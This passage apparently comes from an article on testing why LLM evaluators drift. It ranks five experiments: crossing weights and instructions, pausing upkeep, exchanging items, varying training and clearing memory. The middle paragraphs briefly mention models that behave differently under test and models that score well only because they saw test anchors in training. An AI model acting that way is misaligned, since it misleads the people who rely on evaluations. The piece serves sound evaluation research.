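The shop can also give an evaluator the same knowledge at runtime or in training. It can write in the rubric that answers about late parcels need a new delivery date, or train the evaluator on examples that follow the rule. In the experiments by Kleinkop and colleagues, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, helped revise the prompts of weaker evaluators. Any improvement came from a runtime change to the weaker evaluators, but it may have depended on what the stronger model learned in training. An experiment can still measure the effect of a particular change while other things stay fixed, which is what the shop needs to know before making it.

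Most operators can see only what goes into an evaluator and what comes out. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model may behave differently under test, a finite set of tests can't single out one explanation of its behaviour. It can only rule out explanations that predict results other than those observed. The five designs do better than passive testing because the operator changes a suspected cause and observes the effect. If the grades move when only the weights are swapped, the weights affect the grades, but the grades don't show what in the weights is responsible. A new version that scores well on the anchors may apply the rubric better, or it may have seen the anchors in training.

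The results also may not carry over to the next version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that a model's answers to a fixed set of questions can't guarantee how it will behave after an update, though it doesn't claim that such failures are common in ordinary training. Even if a crossed experiment shows that one update did little harm, the shop should test the next one.

### Which experiment to run first

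The table ranks the designs by how well they discriminate between the accounts.

| Rank | Experiment | What it can decide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross weights and instructions | The effect of each, and whether they interact | Few gradings, but needs both sets of weights |
| 2 | Stop upkeep for part of the workload | Whether grading decays without upkeep | Months of work and many human labels |
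| 3 | Exchange evaluators and items | Whether a new rubric can rescue an old evaluator | A complete archive and hundreds of labels |
| 4 | Train differently, run alike | Whether training affects performance on new items | Several training runs and new labels |
| 5 | Clear the memory | Whether accumulated context affects grades | Very low |

Crossing comes first because it is the only one of the five experiments designed to vary both causes in every combination. Grading 200 anchors three times in each of the four combinations takes 2,400 calls, which would cost less than $4 at the price *Who Drifted* gives for its stronger evaluator. But crossing uses old items, so it can't replace the upkeep experiment. Having both rubrics grade every answer makes the upkeep experiment affordable for an ordinary company, which could run it for a few months after the crossing.

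Clearing the memory ranks last because it tests only one part of the surroundings and doesn't apply to an evaluator that keeps no memory between calls. For one that does, it is still the sensible experiment to run first, because it takes an afternoon and needs no new human labels. The training experiment suits a research group better than a shop.

No published study appears to have run any of the five experiments in full. Singh and colleagues did the most, running the training half of two, and could complete both by giving their stored evaluators a second set of instructions.
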